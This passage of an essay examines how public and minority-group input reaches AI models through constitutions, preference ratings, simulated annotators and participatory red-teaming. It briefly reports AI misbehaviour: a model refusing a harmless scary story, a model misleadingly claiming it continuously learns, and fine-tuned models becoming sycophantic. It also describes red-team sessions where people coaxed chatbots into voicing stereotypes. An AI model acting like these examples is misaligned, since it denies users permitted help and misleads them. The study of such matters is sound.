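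None of these tests directly measured whether the models followed their constitutions, and Huang and colleagues say they had no method for doing so. Instead, they give examples from prompts that two of them wrote to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it wasn't, while the Standard model declined to take a view. But the Public model also refused to write a scary story about death, which the researchers connect to a principle favouring the response that is "least scary". When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to continuously learn and improve, which was misleading at best. The researchers trace this claim to a principle about learning from mistakes, though whoever proposed that principle presumably wanted the AI to actually improve.

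### One principle in a released model

Anthropic added only one principle from the public constitution to those it uses for Claude, an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to disabled people. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which accompanied the release of three models in March 2024, describes this addition and states that most of Claude's principles were the same as those the company had published in May 2023. Anthropic chose which of the public's 75 principles would go into the product, and participants had no vote on that choice.

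This is still a real change, and it is unusually easy to trace. Anyone can follow the principle from three participants' statements, through a merged version and a published score threshold, to a product that people used. Anthropic also reports that adding the principle reduced stereotype bias. Huang and colleagues made a weaker claim about their own controlled comparison, and comparing Claude 3 with earlier Claude models couldn't show whether the principle caused the reduction, because so much else had changed between them.

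It is unclear whether the principle is still in force. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of short principles with a long prose account of how it wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic now treats that document as the final authority, and any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. The document may still cover concern for disabled people as part of a broader commitment to fairness, or the model may have kept the habit without any written instruction. Either way, that concern is now much harder to trace to the people who voted in 2023. A public contribution to a constitution lasts only until the next rewrite unless the developer records where each part came from.

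### OpenAI asks about answers instead of rules

The Americans who voted in 2023 saw the proposed rules but not what a model would do with them. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), by contrast, about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged chatbot answers without reading the Model Spec, the document their judgments might change. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI had earlier run pilot studies of a similar size, and reported in February 2025 that these had informed some changes to the Model Spec.

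OpenAI chose prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. A model wrote three answers to each prompt from different points of view, and GPT-4o wrote a fourth. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and gave reasons. Ranking answers is a concrete task, which helps people who have no opinion on abstract principles. But participants could comment only on problems that OpenAI had thought to include. For example, people who claim disability benefits could not contribute their experience of them if no prompt concerned those benefits.

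The company then had GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the 80% agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec itself. The average also hides who disagreed. Everyone might differ from the Spec on one judgment in five, or a fifth of the participants might differ from it on nearly everything. The second case would matter much more to a marginalized group. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

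OpenAI tried two methods of turning rankings into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the preferences and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher's method picked up more nuance. In one conversation, it showed that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But it is slower, and OpenAI doubts that it would work with many more participants.

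OpenAI staff decided what to adopt, weighing the participants' preferences against product plans already under way, safety policy, and risks that nobody could see from a single prompt. The company says it is less likely to accept changes proposed by the public to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so participants had the least influence over the rules that users and developers can't override.

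According to *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by LLMBase, which sells access to chatbots, OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. OpenAI rejected a popular proposal to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had done more research and product work.

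Some of OpenAI's rejections can be defended. Participants judged answers one at a time and had no occasion to think about what would happen if someone sent a million personalised political messages. A developer that can overrule a majority can also protect a minority from it, which the public constitution's scoring formula doesn't always do. But the company decides when to use that power, and a minority can't invoke it. OpenAI also never went back to participants with the final proposals, and acknowledges that its interpretation may not perfectly match what they meant.

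OpenAI updated the Spec on September 12, 2025, just over two weeks after publishing the study. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the update included "several other improvements based on public input" from the process. The notes on the next updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, don't mention collective alignment again and mainly concern mental health, teenagers and other subjects.

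Changing the Spec doesn't immediately change a model. OpenAI says it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training can lag behind the document or teach something that conflicts with it. The company has since released tests that measure how well its models comply with each section. Running those tests on models from before and after September 2025 would show whether compliance improved on the passages that participants influenced, though any improvement could come from other changes in training rather than the public's input.

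### Fifteen thousand criteria

The same participants also supplied criteria for good answers, which OpenAI published as a dataset in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as a way to see why people prefer one answer to another. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could write their own. Language models then filtered out unclear or irrelevant criteria, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

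Hitzig and colleagues released two versions. The full version keeps all usable criteria, including ones that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility. They say the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

The scoring of the full version also favours widely rated criteria, though less obviously. Each criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person writes and rates 10 counts for 10 × 1 = 10, while one that 16 people rate 6 on average counts for 6 × 2 = 12. It makes sense to trust a rating more when more people have given it, but participants never saw each other's written criteria, so only the ones OpenAI had prepared could collect many ratings. Someone who noticed a problem that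 everyone else, including OpenAI, had missed would start with a disadvantage.

In one published example, the prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to more than one wife) in rural Senegal. Somebody suggested that the answer should include Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice. Another criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The core version recommends using simple analogies but doesn't mention religion, so anyone who saw only that version wouldn't know that religion had come up.

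The core version can also include concerns that matter to people with little power. For a question about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, one of its four criteria is that the answer should not imply that less well-off people are lazy. Benefit claimants would probably agree with that criterion, and in this case the crowd did too.

The criteria partly capture people's preferences. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts, and they preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking more accurately, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. This suggests that the scores are better at describing a group's average opinion than the opinion of any one member.

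Hitzig and colleagues then scored several models in the GPT-5 family, which typically met about two of the four core criteria. The lowest scorer was an internal version that complied with harmful requests more often. They offer CoVal mainly as a diagnostic and research tool, and warn against treating a high score as proof of quality. CoVal could help a developer find out which people a model disappoints, but nobody has yet shown that it led to a change in a released model.

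### Conversations without a vote

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes a series of dialogues in 2026 with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company wanted to learn how people in these traditions think good character forms, and hoped the conversations might inform Claude's constitution, its training and the behaviours Anthropic tests. The company says it isn't trying to align Claude with any one tradition.

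At one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how other people help someone behave well. A mentor, for example, can act as an outside conscience for a person under pressure to go against their own values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether a model could use something similar, so they gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making, they saw markedly less misaligned behaviour on several internal tests.

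Anthropic thought of this tool, built it and judged the results, drawing on the scholars' observation about people. Nobody voted for it. Still, a single conversation led to a measurable change in behaviour, though only in an experiment, and OpenAI has not shown as much for the rankings by 1,000 people. A conversation can also produce an option that is missing from a survey's list of choices.

The same could be true of groups with less standing than clergy and professors. Someone with years of experience of disability benefits might tell a developer that the usual mistake is to answer before asking whether a person's wages vary from month to month. That suggestion about how the chatbot should work would be hard to express as a ranking or to get past a consensus threshold. But a developer has to invite such people first, and in a dialogue nothing obliges it to invite a balanced range of people.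 Anthropic says it will next speak to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, and it's unclear whether a claimants' organisation would count as a civic institution.

The tool experiment is also at an early stage. Anthropic hasn't published figures for it, and is still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from stopping to reflect. Anthropic could test this by giving Claude a tool that returns a neutral message at the same moments. If that worked just as well, the scholars' idea about an outside conscience would still have led to something useful, but the benefit would come mostly from the pause.

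## Ratings and labels: whose judgments reach the trained model

Outsiders can read a constitution to see whether it includes a particular idea. Ratings and labels are harder to trace because a developer combines thousands of them into a single training signal. A marginalized group's judgments can be lost at several points, sometimes before rating begins.

### Four versions of the same answer

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers are secular, religious raters will still pick one, and the developer will learn nothing about what they wanted.

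To see how often this might happen, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and chose among four answers to each. Three answers were designed to express different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary response. The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular, rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression.

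People in every country varied widely in how secular and how self-expressive they were. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model classify the answers. In English, all 21 answered almost entirely in secular and self-expressive terms. Only 41% of the participants were at least as secular as the least secular model and at least as self-expressive as the least self-expressive one.

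That figure may exaggerate the gap a little, because the main analysis left out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer. The tilt was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. But most preference data is in English. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. Someone who depends on a monthly benefit payment may well want an answer that puts the safety of that payment first. If the same pattern holds for questions about benefits, most sets of four won't include one.

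Zhang and colleagues propose making the candidate answers differ on purpose. They ask one model to write all four answers together, instead of sampling them independently, and tell it that the answers should represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer to 60% and the share containing a survival-oriented answer to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters for training, using prompts from PRISM, a 2024 forerunner of their own dataset. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated the answers. The dataset links each rating to the rater's background and to a short statement of how they want AI to behave. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge that consistently favored one value, such as tradition. Models trained on PRISM's original answers hardly moved toward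 the favored value, even though those answers came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead used dissimilar answers from a single model, the fine-tuned versions beat the one without fine-tuning in roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

The experiment shows that a perfectly consistent preference can fail to register because the options are too alike. It doesn't show that people would like the retrained models, since the same judge picked the training answers and scored the results.

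The researchers then used dissimilar candidate answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them not in English. The 3,603 paid annotators were separate from the 15,000 survey participants. Despite the dataset's name, they were a panel of individuals recruited through a data-labeling platform. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt. Researchers can therefore see where raters disagree, but ten raters can still miss small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen raters will include none of its members.

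How much the candidate answers differ also depends on what the model can write. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have already learned about other values but don't express them by default. That is plausible for religion, because so much has been written about it, but less plausible for the practical knowledge of a small group, such as how people with irregular wages manage their reporting. If the model hasn't learned this, none of its four answers will mention it, and raters who know it can't vote for it.

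### Ten raters out of a hundred

Minority judgments can also disappear when the options differ and everyone rates them honestly. Suppose someone asks the benefits chatbot how to prepare for a review of their claim. Answer C is clear and well organized, but advises them to prove they aren't just being lazy. Answer D leaves that out but is a little harder to follow. Of 100 raters, 90 choose C for its clarity. The other ten have been through such reviews, find C demeaning, and choose D.

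Let g be the reward for C minus the reward for D. Training a reward model on all 100 comparisons pushes down this total:

loss = −90 log σ(g) − 10 log σ(−g)

The minimum is at σ(g) = 0.9, so g is ln 9, or about 2.2. The ten objections have stopped the gap from growing further, but C still earns the higher reward, so the chatbot will learn to write answers like C.

If a developer cleans the data first, the judgments of the ten will have even less influence. Suppose the developer has many comparisons like this one, each judged by three people drawn at random from the same population. The table shows what happens if it keeps every rating, takes a majority vote, or keeps only the comparisons on which all three agree.

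| What the developer keeps | Labels favoring D | Reward gap in favor of C |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 10% | 2.2 |
| The majority vote of three raters | 2.8% | 3.5 |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 0.14% | 6.6 |

The majority favors D only when at least two of the three raters come from the dissenting 10%. This happens 2.8% of the time, including the 0.1% of cases in which all three do.

The final stage of training can widen the gap again. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. A setting called β controls how closely the chatbot stays to its starting version. If that version is equally likely to give either answer, a 90–10 split among raters leads in theory to odds of 9^(1/β) in favor of C. With β at 1, the chatbot would give C nine times in ten, matching the raters, but with β at 0.1, which researchers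 used in one of the experiments below, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one. Real training moves toward this extreme but stops well short of it, so a view held by a tenth of raters may shape far less than a tenth of the answers. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) also describes evidence that optimizing against a single reward model makes outputs more alike.

Comparisons also discard how strongly people feel. Suppose the same 100 people scored the answers from 0 to 100. If the 90 gave C a 70 and D a 65, while the ten gave C a 0 and D a 65, the average would be 63 for C and 65 for D, so D would win. Averaging scores can therefore protect a minority that objects strongly to something the majority only slightly prefers. It won't help a minority whose objection is mild, and it rewards people who exaggerate.

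With either method, the developer doesn't learn why the ten objected. Deleting the remark about laziness from C would probably suit all 100 people, but nobody can vote for that answer if it isn't among the candidates. Written explanations would help. Annotators gave them in 44% of the Community Alignment comparisons, and a developer who read ten explanations mentioning the same phrase could remove that phrase.

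Quality control can make matters worse. Developers have good reason to remove raters who click at random, but if they identify these raters by how often they disagree with the majority, a claimant who keeps objecting to demeaning answers about benefits will look careless. Removing the ten who chose D leaves 90 votes for C and none for D, so the data no longer limit the gap between C and D. Zhang and colleagues instead used attention tests and had people audit the written explanations, which can catch careless work without penalizing an unusual opinion.

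### Text by a group and text about it

The arithmetic shows how judgments could disappear, but not how much the source of the data matters in real models. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on this, using text instead of ratings. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them and built 45,540 pairs of sentences from the replies. Each pair applies a stereotype to queer people in one sentence and to straight or cisgender people in the other. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the sentence about queer people as more likely, so 50 means no difference.

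They then fine-tuned 16 models on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues, and separately on tweets about similar topics, using just over four million sentences of each. After publication, they corrected a bug in their evaluation code. The table gives the corrected means and two figures calculated from the individual models' corrected scores.

| Version | Mean score | Mean distance from 50 | Models below 50 |
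|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.5 | 16.5 | 0 of 16 |
| After news | 57.2 | 9.2 | 4 of 16 |
| After tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 | 8 of 16 |

The corrected paper still gives average reductions of 10.28 points for news and 17.98 for tweets, but an arithmetic error in one model's row inflates both. Calculated from the means, the reductions are about 9.3 and 17.0.

Felkner and colleagues conclude that direct community input is a valuable signal. By mean score, tweets look far better than news, but half of the models trained on tweets overshot and became more likely to apply the stereotypes to straight and cisgender people. Their scores offset those of the models that remained biased against queer people, bringing the mean close to 50. Measured by distance from 50, the advantage of tweets over news shrinks to less than two points. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet defined what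 a score below 50 means, and say LGBTQ+ people should help decide.

The tweets also barely qualify as community input. The researchers found them by searching for hashtags and the numbers of anti-trans bills, so allies or journalists presumably wrote some of them. Tweets also differ from news in style as well as authorship. Survey respondents agreed to take part, but the people who wrote the tweets didn't know about the project. The training result therefore comes from scraping and is weak evidence for what willing contributors could achieve. The models were small even by 2023 standards, and the fine-tuned ones had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

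### Changing who does the rating

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to gender-related prompts. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, producing 27,375 ratings. When several people rated the same answer, they disagreed about 85% of the time.

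The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. In other experiments they pooled the groups and varied a technical choice, such as the rating scale. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. The differences below are averages across the seven models.

| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
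| Women's ratings or men's | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| White participants' ratings or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or another training method, GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| Every rating or unanimous ratings only | Toxicity | 0.203 |

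Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, and feedback from White and liberal participants produced higher scores for emotional awareness. Technical choices changed the models more than the raters' identity did, shifting toxicity by 1.3 to nearly six times as much as replacing men's ratings with women's. The experiments changed one thing at a time, so they can't measure what percentage of the overall effect comes from technical choices.

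The largest difference may come partly from the amount of data, since people disagreed about 85% of answers and keeping only unanimous ratings discards all of those. But quantity can't explain everything. Averaging the ratings leaves only one score per answer, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating did (0.242). Using one rater's score for each answer reduced it by only 0.146, and majority voting by 0.158. This fits the example of the laziness remark, since an average on a five-point scale preserves some of the strength of a minority's objection and a majority vote doesn't.

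Lower toxicity does not guarantee better representation, however. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Those models may have been less sensitive. It is also possible that GPT-4o-mini, the judge, rated emotional awareness more as White participants did, and so gave the models lower scores for reflecting Black participants' judgments. The researchers report that the judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which is consistent with either explanation.

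Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) come closest to a replication in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They compared models trained on the preferences of all 1,394 PRISM raters with usable data against models trained on those of a panel of 145. They chose the panel by sortition, the quota-based random selection used for citizens' assemblies, so that it roughly matched US adults on seven traits, including age, ethnicity, religion and education. The standard was the 75 principles that Americans had helped write for Anthropic in 2023. GPT-5.2 generated 40 questions for each principle and judged the models' answers.

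The model trained on the panel beat the one trained on everybody 61.8% of the time, with about a tenth of the data. Sana and colleagues credit demographic representativeness, but results from their second method cast some doubt on this. That method keeps all the raters but weights each by their chance of being selected for a panel, and the researchers prove that its training objective equals the average over all the panels they might have drawn. If representativeness explained most of the gain, the weighted model should have done about as well as the panel model, but it beat the unweighted model only 52.0% of the time. The panel's larger lead might come from that particular draw, since they tested only one panel at each model size, or from training repeatedly on a small dataset. The researchers partly addressed the second possibility by training the panel model for fewer steps, which narrowed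 the gaps slightly and left the ranking unchanged.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members lived in the United States, and others stood in for Americans who shared their age, religion and other traits. A Londoner of the right age can fill a demographic quota without knowing anything about American benefits offices. Even on a perfectly representative panel, a small minority could lose every comparison.

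One alternative to averaging people's ratings is to give each person their own model. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. After one answer from each, participants chose a model tailored to their own earlier ratings 31.8% of the time, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5% of the time, the generic starting model 22.0% of the time, and a model given only a description of them 17.7% of the time.

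Most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings, and tailoring added little, which seems encouraging for anyone who hopes a single model can serve many people. The study can't show that the diversity of the ratings helped, because it didn't train a model on an equally large but less diverse set. Much of the pooled model's advantage also disappeared once the researchers accounted for its longer answers. Both fine-tuned models had become more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree), and participants tended to reward this. A benefit claimant might likewise enjoy the warm praise in answer B and discover its mistake when a payment stops.

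### Asking a model to answer for the group

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to answer in their place. They might tell it to rate a comment as a Black woman with a college degree would. Some projects simulate entire populations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes PERSONA, a dataset of invented prompts and feedback from 1,500 simulated users.

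Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared ratings produced by this kind of prompting with those of the people it imitates. They had 23 openly available models, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt, rate tweets, emails and Reddit comments that 971 people had already rated for intimacy, politeness or offensiveness. For each demographic group, they compared the distributions of the models' and the group's ratings on a scale from 0 (opposite extremes) to 1 (identical).

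Without a profile, the models matched White, college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile slightly improved the match with every group in models trained only to continue text. In models trained to follow instructions, which are the ones people normally use, it improved the match with some groups and worsened it with others. Telling these models to answer as a Black annotator lowered their match with Black annotators by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, the drop on offensiveness was 0.087, the largest in the study.

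The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but prompting for a Black annotator raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet prompting for a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Many of the models already overestimated offensiveness, so these increases moved their ratings further from those of the people they were supposed to represent. All three tasks were in English, and larger models were no better at adopting a profile.

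Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) report more favorable results in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, which tried every combination of the available traits on five models and five tasks. For toxicity, one to three well-chosen traits improved agreement with human annotators in four of the five models. Adding more traits usually hurt, and for politeness four of the models did best with no traits. The best combination also varied from model to model. Eight traits give 255 combinations, so the best one will look good partly by luck. A developer hoping to avoid the expense of human ratings would still need them to find a reliable combination.

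Models can also fail to reflect a group that is well represented in the data. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model gives a label that no human annotator gave. They used these cases to profile four small models, then compared the profiles with those of the annotators. When they drew the model profiles from three other datasets, the models were consistently least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the largest group of annotators in the comparison. Lai and colleagues suspect that pretraining text underrepresents African views of what is offensive. If so, hiring more African annotators won't fix the problem unless training changes too. The finding is tentative because the method reduces each model to three numbers, which may partly explain why the results were nearly identical across models.

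Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct comparison because they simulated people who had just done the same task. GPT-4o played each returning PRISM participant, using their demographics and what they had written about their values and wishes. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the four models almost perfectly. But they identified a person's favorite only 32% of the time when they held their own conversations and 40% when they read that person's conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own scores and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones and raised different topics from them. A developer that looked only at the overall ranking would think the simulation had worked and would have difficulty seeing whose preferences it got wrong.

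Simulation creates a further problem for groups that have already contributed data. A developer could collect rankings from claimants once, train a model to predict them, and consult that model about every later product. The components for this already exist. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes OpinionGPT, a model with eleven small add-ons, each trained only on data from one demographic group, such as older people or Latin Americans. Others have proposed combining several such "community" models to make a system's answers reflect a whole population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this relies on each model representing its community well, "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption".

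There is a reasonable case for reusing what people have already said, since it would spare over-researched groups another round of questions and people's wishes may not change very fast. When Kirk and colleagues showed the PRISM participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. But the researchers knew this only because they had gone back, obtained fresh consent and paid people again. Nearly half the participants edited their statements when given the chance, though most changes were small. Participants were also much more comfortable with systems that learn from their explicit judgments than with those that infer their preferences from information such as demographics or chat history.

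Simulating a group also weakens the real group's bargaining position. Most of claimants' power lies in normally being able to refuse to supply more rankings if they dislike how a developer used the earlier ones. If the developer can generate further rankings itself, their refusal has little effect on it, and as with the Havasupai blood samples, one agreement can end up covering uses that nobody mentioned at the time. The simulation would also go out of date without warning. If the government changed the earnings limit, or benefits offices began treating irregular wages differently, the model would still give high ratings to answers that suited the old rules, and the developer would have to ask claimants again to find out.

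## Red-teaming by the people a model may harm

Raters judge the answers a developer shows them, but red-teamers must first get the model to produce bad answers. Members of a marginalized group may have to prompt a chatbot until it insults people like them, read the insult, and then judge how bad it is. For example, a claimant testing the benefits chatbot would succeed by getting it to call claimants lazy.

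Developers could spare people this by using other testers, but testers tend to focus on the harms they know. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) point out that most testers in earlier exercises were white, cisgender, heterosexual and not disabled. Most red-teaming was also in English. Testers like these can easily miss an insult that only its targets would recognize. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that people have more authority to judge offences against their own group, which would be a reason to involve them even if outsiders were equally accurate.

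### Twenty people from regional universities

Some prejudices are hard for outsiders to spot because they sound like common sense. South Koreans use *jibangdae* as a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, and people who attended one may face lower expectations at work and in dating. The prejudice is easily mistaken for a fair judgment of merit, although family income and where applicants live also affect who gets into a prestigious university.

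In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to test chatbots for this stereotype. They advertised on two Korean online forums, warned that the study might involve offensive content, and received 117 applications. Applicants described how the stereotype had affected them and filled in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms, which led the researchers to exclude seven people. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour.

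Each session began with a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming. Participants then had 45 minutes to draw out the stereotype from a commercial chatbot (ChatGPT for 16 of the 20). They rated how harmful each result was and explained why. They also completed psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task, and finished with a breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and anyone could stop early with full pay. One person asked to stop ten minutes early.

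Participants made 82 attempts. By their own judgment, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge them by their group) | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 |
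| Positive feelings | No significant change | 0.08 |

The effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. (The last two figures are calculated from the study's test statistics.) If those changes followed a normal distribution, an effect of 1.08 would mean about 86% of people became more distressed. The effect size measures how consistently distress rose, but not by how many points.

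The drop in collective self-esteem is less certain, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). It came mainly from how participants thought others regarded their group and how worthy they felt as members of it. Their own opinion of the group didn't change significantly. Individual self-esteem seems to have fallen slightly, though Kim and colleagues describe it as stable. A study of 20 people would often miss a change that small. Participants who reported putting in more effort tended to lose more self-esteem.

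### Pride, hurt and wanting more time

Five participants reacted in ways that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, a feeling that their future might not turn out well, and accepting the chatbot's discriminatory statements instead of contesting them. Nobody later reported lasting distress to the team.

Several people found a chatbot's prejudice harder to dismiss than one person's opinion, because the model had learned from what so many people had written. One said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Many participants were relieved when a chatbot refused to insult them, but frustrated that they hadn't completed the task. One person, whose attempts all failed, felt ashamed of having used personal experience to try to make a model call them inferior.

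Yet 14 of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short. Many were proud of their skill, felt their experience had become a kind of expertise, and came away more wary of chatbots. One of the five the researchers worried about was also proud of succeeding. Another hoped their hurt would help make AI more ethical, "even just a bit".

The evidence for empowerment is weaker than the evidence for distress. None of the questionnaires measured empowerment, and positive feelings did not rise. The evidence comes from interviews conducted by the researchers who ran the sessions and had introduced the task as a contribution to safety. Participants may have been polite to them, but politeness is unlikely to explain complaints that the task was too short.

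The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of insults to one's own group from the effect of reading hostile text for 45 minutes. Graduates of prestigious universities might have found the same task nearly as unpleasant. A second comparison, with regional graduates testing for prejudice against another group, would help show how much the personal connection matters.

The study also measured only immediate effects. Participants filled in the second set of questionnaires before the breathing exercise and debriefing, so some of the distress may have faded within the hour. Distress could also build up over repeated sessions, and Kim and colleagues call for long-term monitoring. The task would probably be less safe elsewhere, because the researchers warned applicants, screened out those with certain trauma symptoms and provided trained observers. They acknowledge that these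 safeguards worked partly because the study was small. A company recruiting hundreds of testers online would find them hard to copy. People who test for a living also face repeated exposure, which researchers have linked to trauma in content moderators.

Kim and colleagues recommend counting good answers as successes too. Participants identified 139 instances of harmful behaviour in the chatbots' responses but only 41 of safe behaviour, and the safe replies were repetitive. One participant said that hearing the same safe answer repeatedly felt hypocritical, and that a chatbot with many ways to discriminate should also have many ways to explain why not to. A developer could use this feedback. Collecting good answers would also partly address Tuck's objection to research that asks communities only about damage, because testers would be gathering examples of what they want from a model.

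The researchers warn against appropriating a community's insights without protecting or recognizing the people who supply them. They report no changes to any of the chatbots as a result of the study, so the participant who hoped to make AI more ethical was relying on an untested assumption that taking part would help do so.

### Does it help to match testers to the target?

Kim's participants believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such probing questions, but the study included no outsiders to compare them with. Weidinger and colleagues made that comparison in January 2024. They recruited 313 people in the United States, paid them at least a local living wage, and gave them rest breaks and chances to opt out. Of these, 225 attacked a proprietary chatbot, and most also annotated conversations. The project produced 8,360 conversations.

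For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions named a target group by race, gender or both. The researchers assigned half of the attacks on each group to its own members and the other half to outsiders. They also had some conversations annotated by members of the target group and some by outsiders.

| Outcome | Members of the target group | Other people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
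| Attack broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Annotator judged that the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Annotator judged that the model broke the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Members of the target group were not significantly better at provoking failures. They were more likely to flag hate speech, but not stereotypes, the subject of the Korean study. Across both rules, the main text reports that members flagged 45% of conversations and outsiders 30%. The tables put the outsiders' figure at 38% or 39%, which makes the gap about six or seven percentage points rather than 15.

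Kim and colleagues cite this work as showing that people rate the same conversation as more harmful when it concerns their own group. This slightly overstates the finding, because only 17% of the conversations had annotators from both inside and outside the group. There is also no independent standard for hate speech, so flagging more conversations isn't necessarily more accurate. Anyone who thinks the targets of an insult are its best judges will see their extra flags as harms that outsiders missed.

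The annotators' written reasons suggest what the differences were about. Members of the target group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Kim's participants also frequently objected to this failure, so outsiders aren't the only people who notice it.

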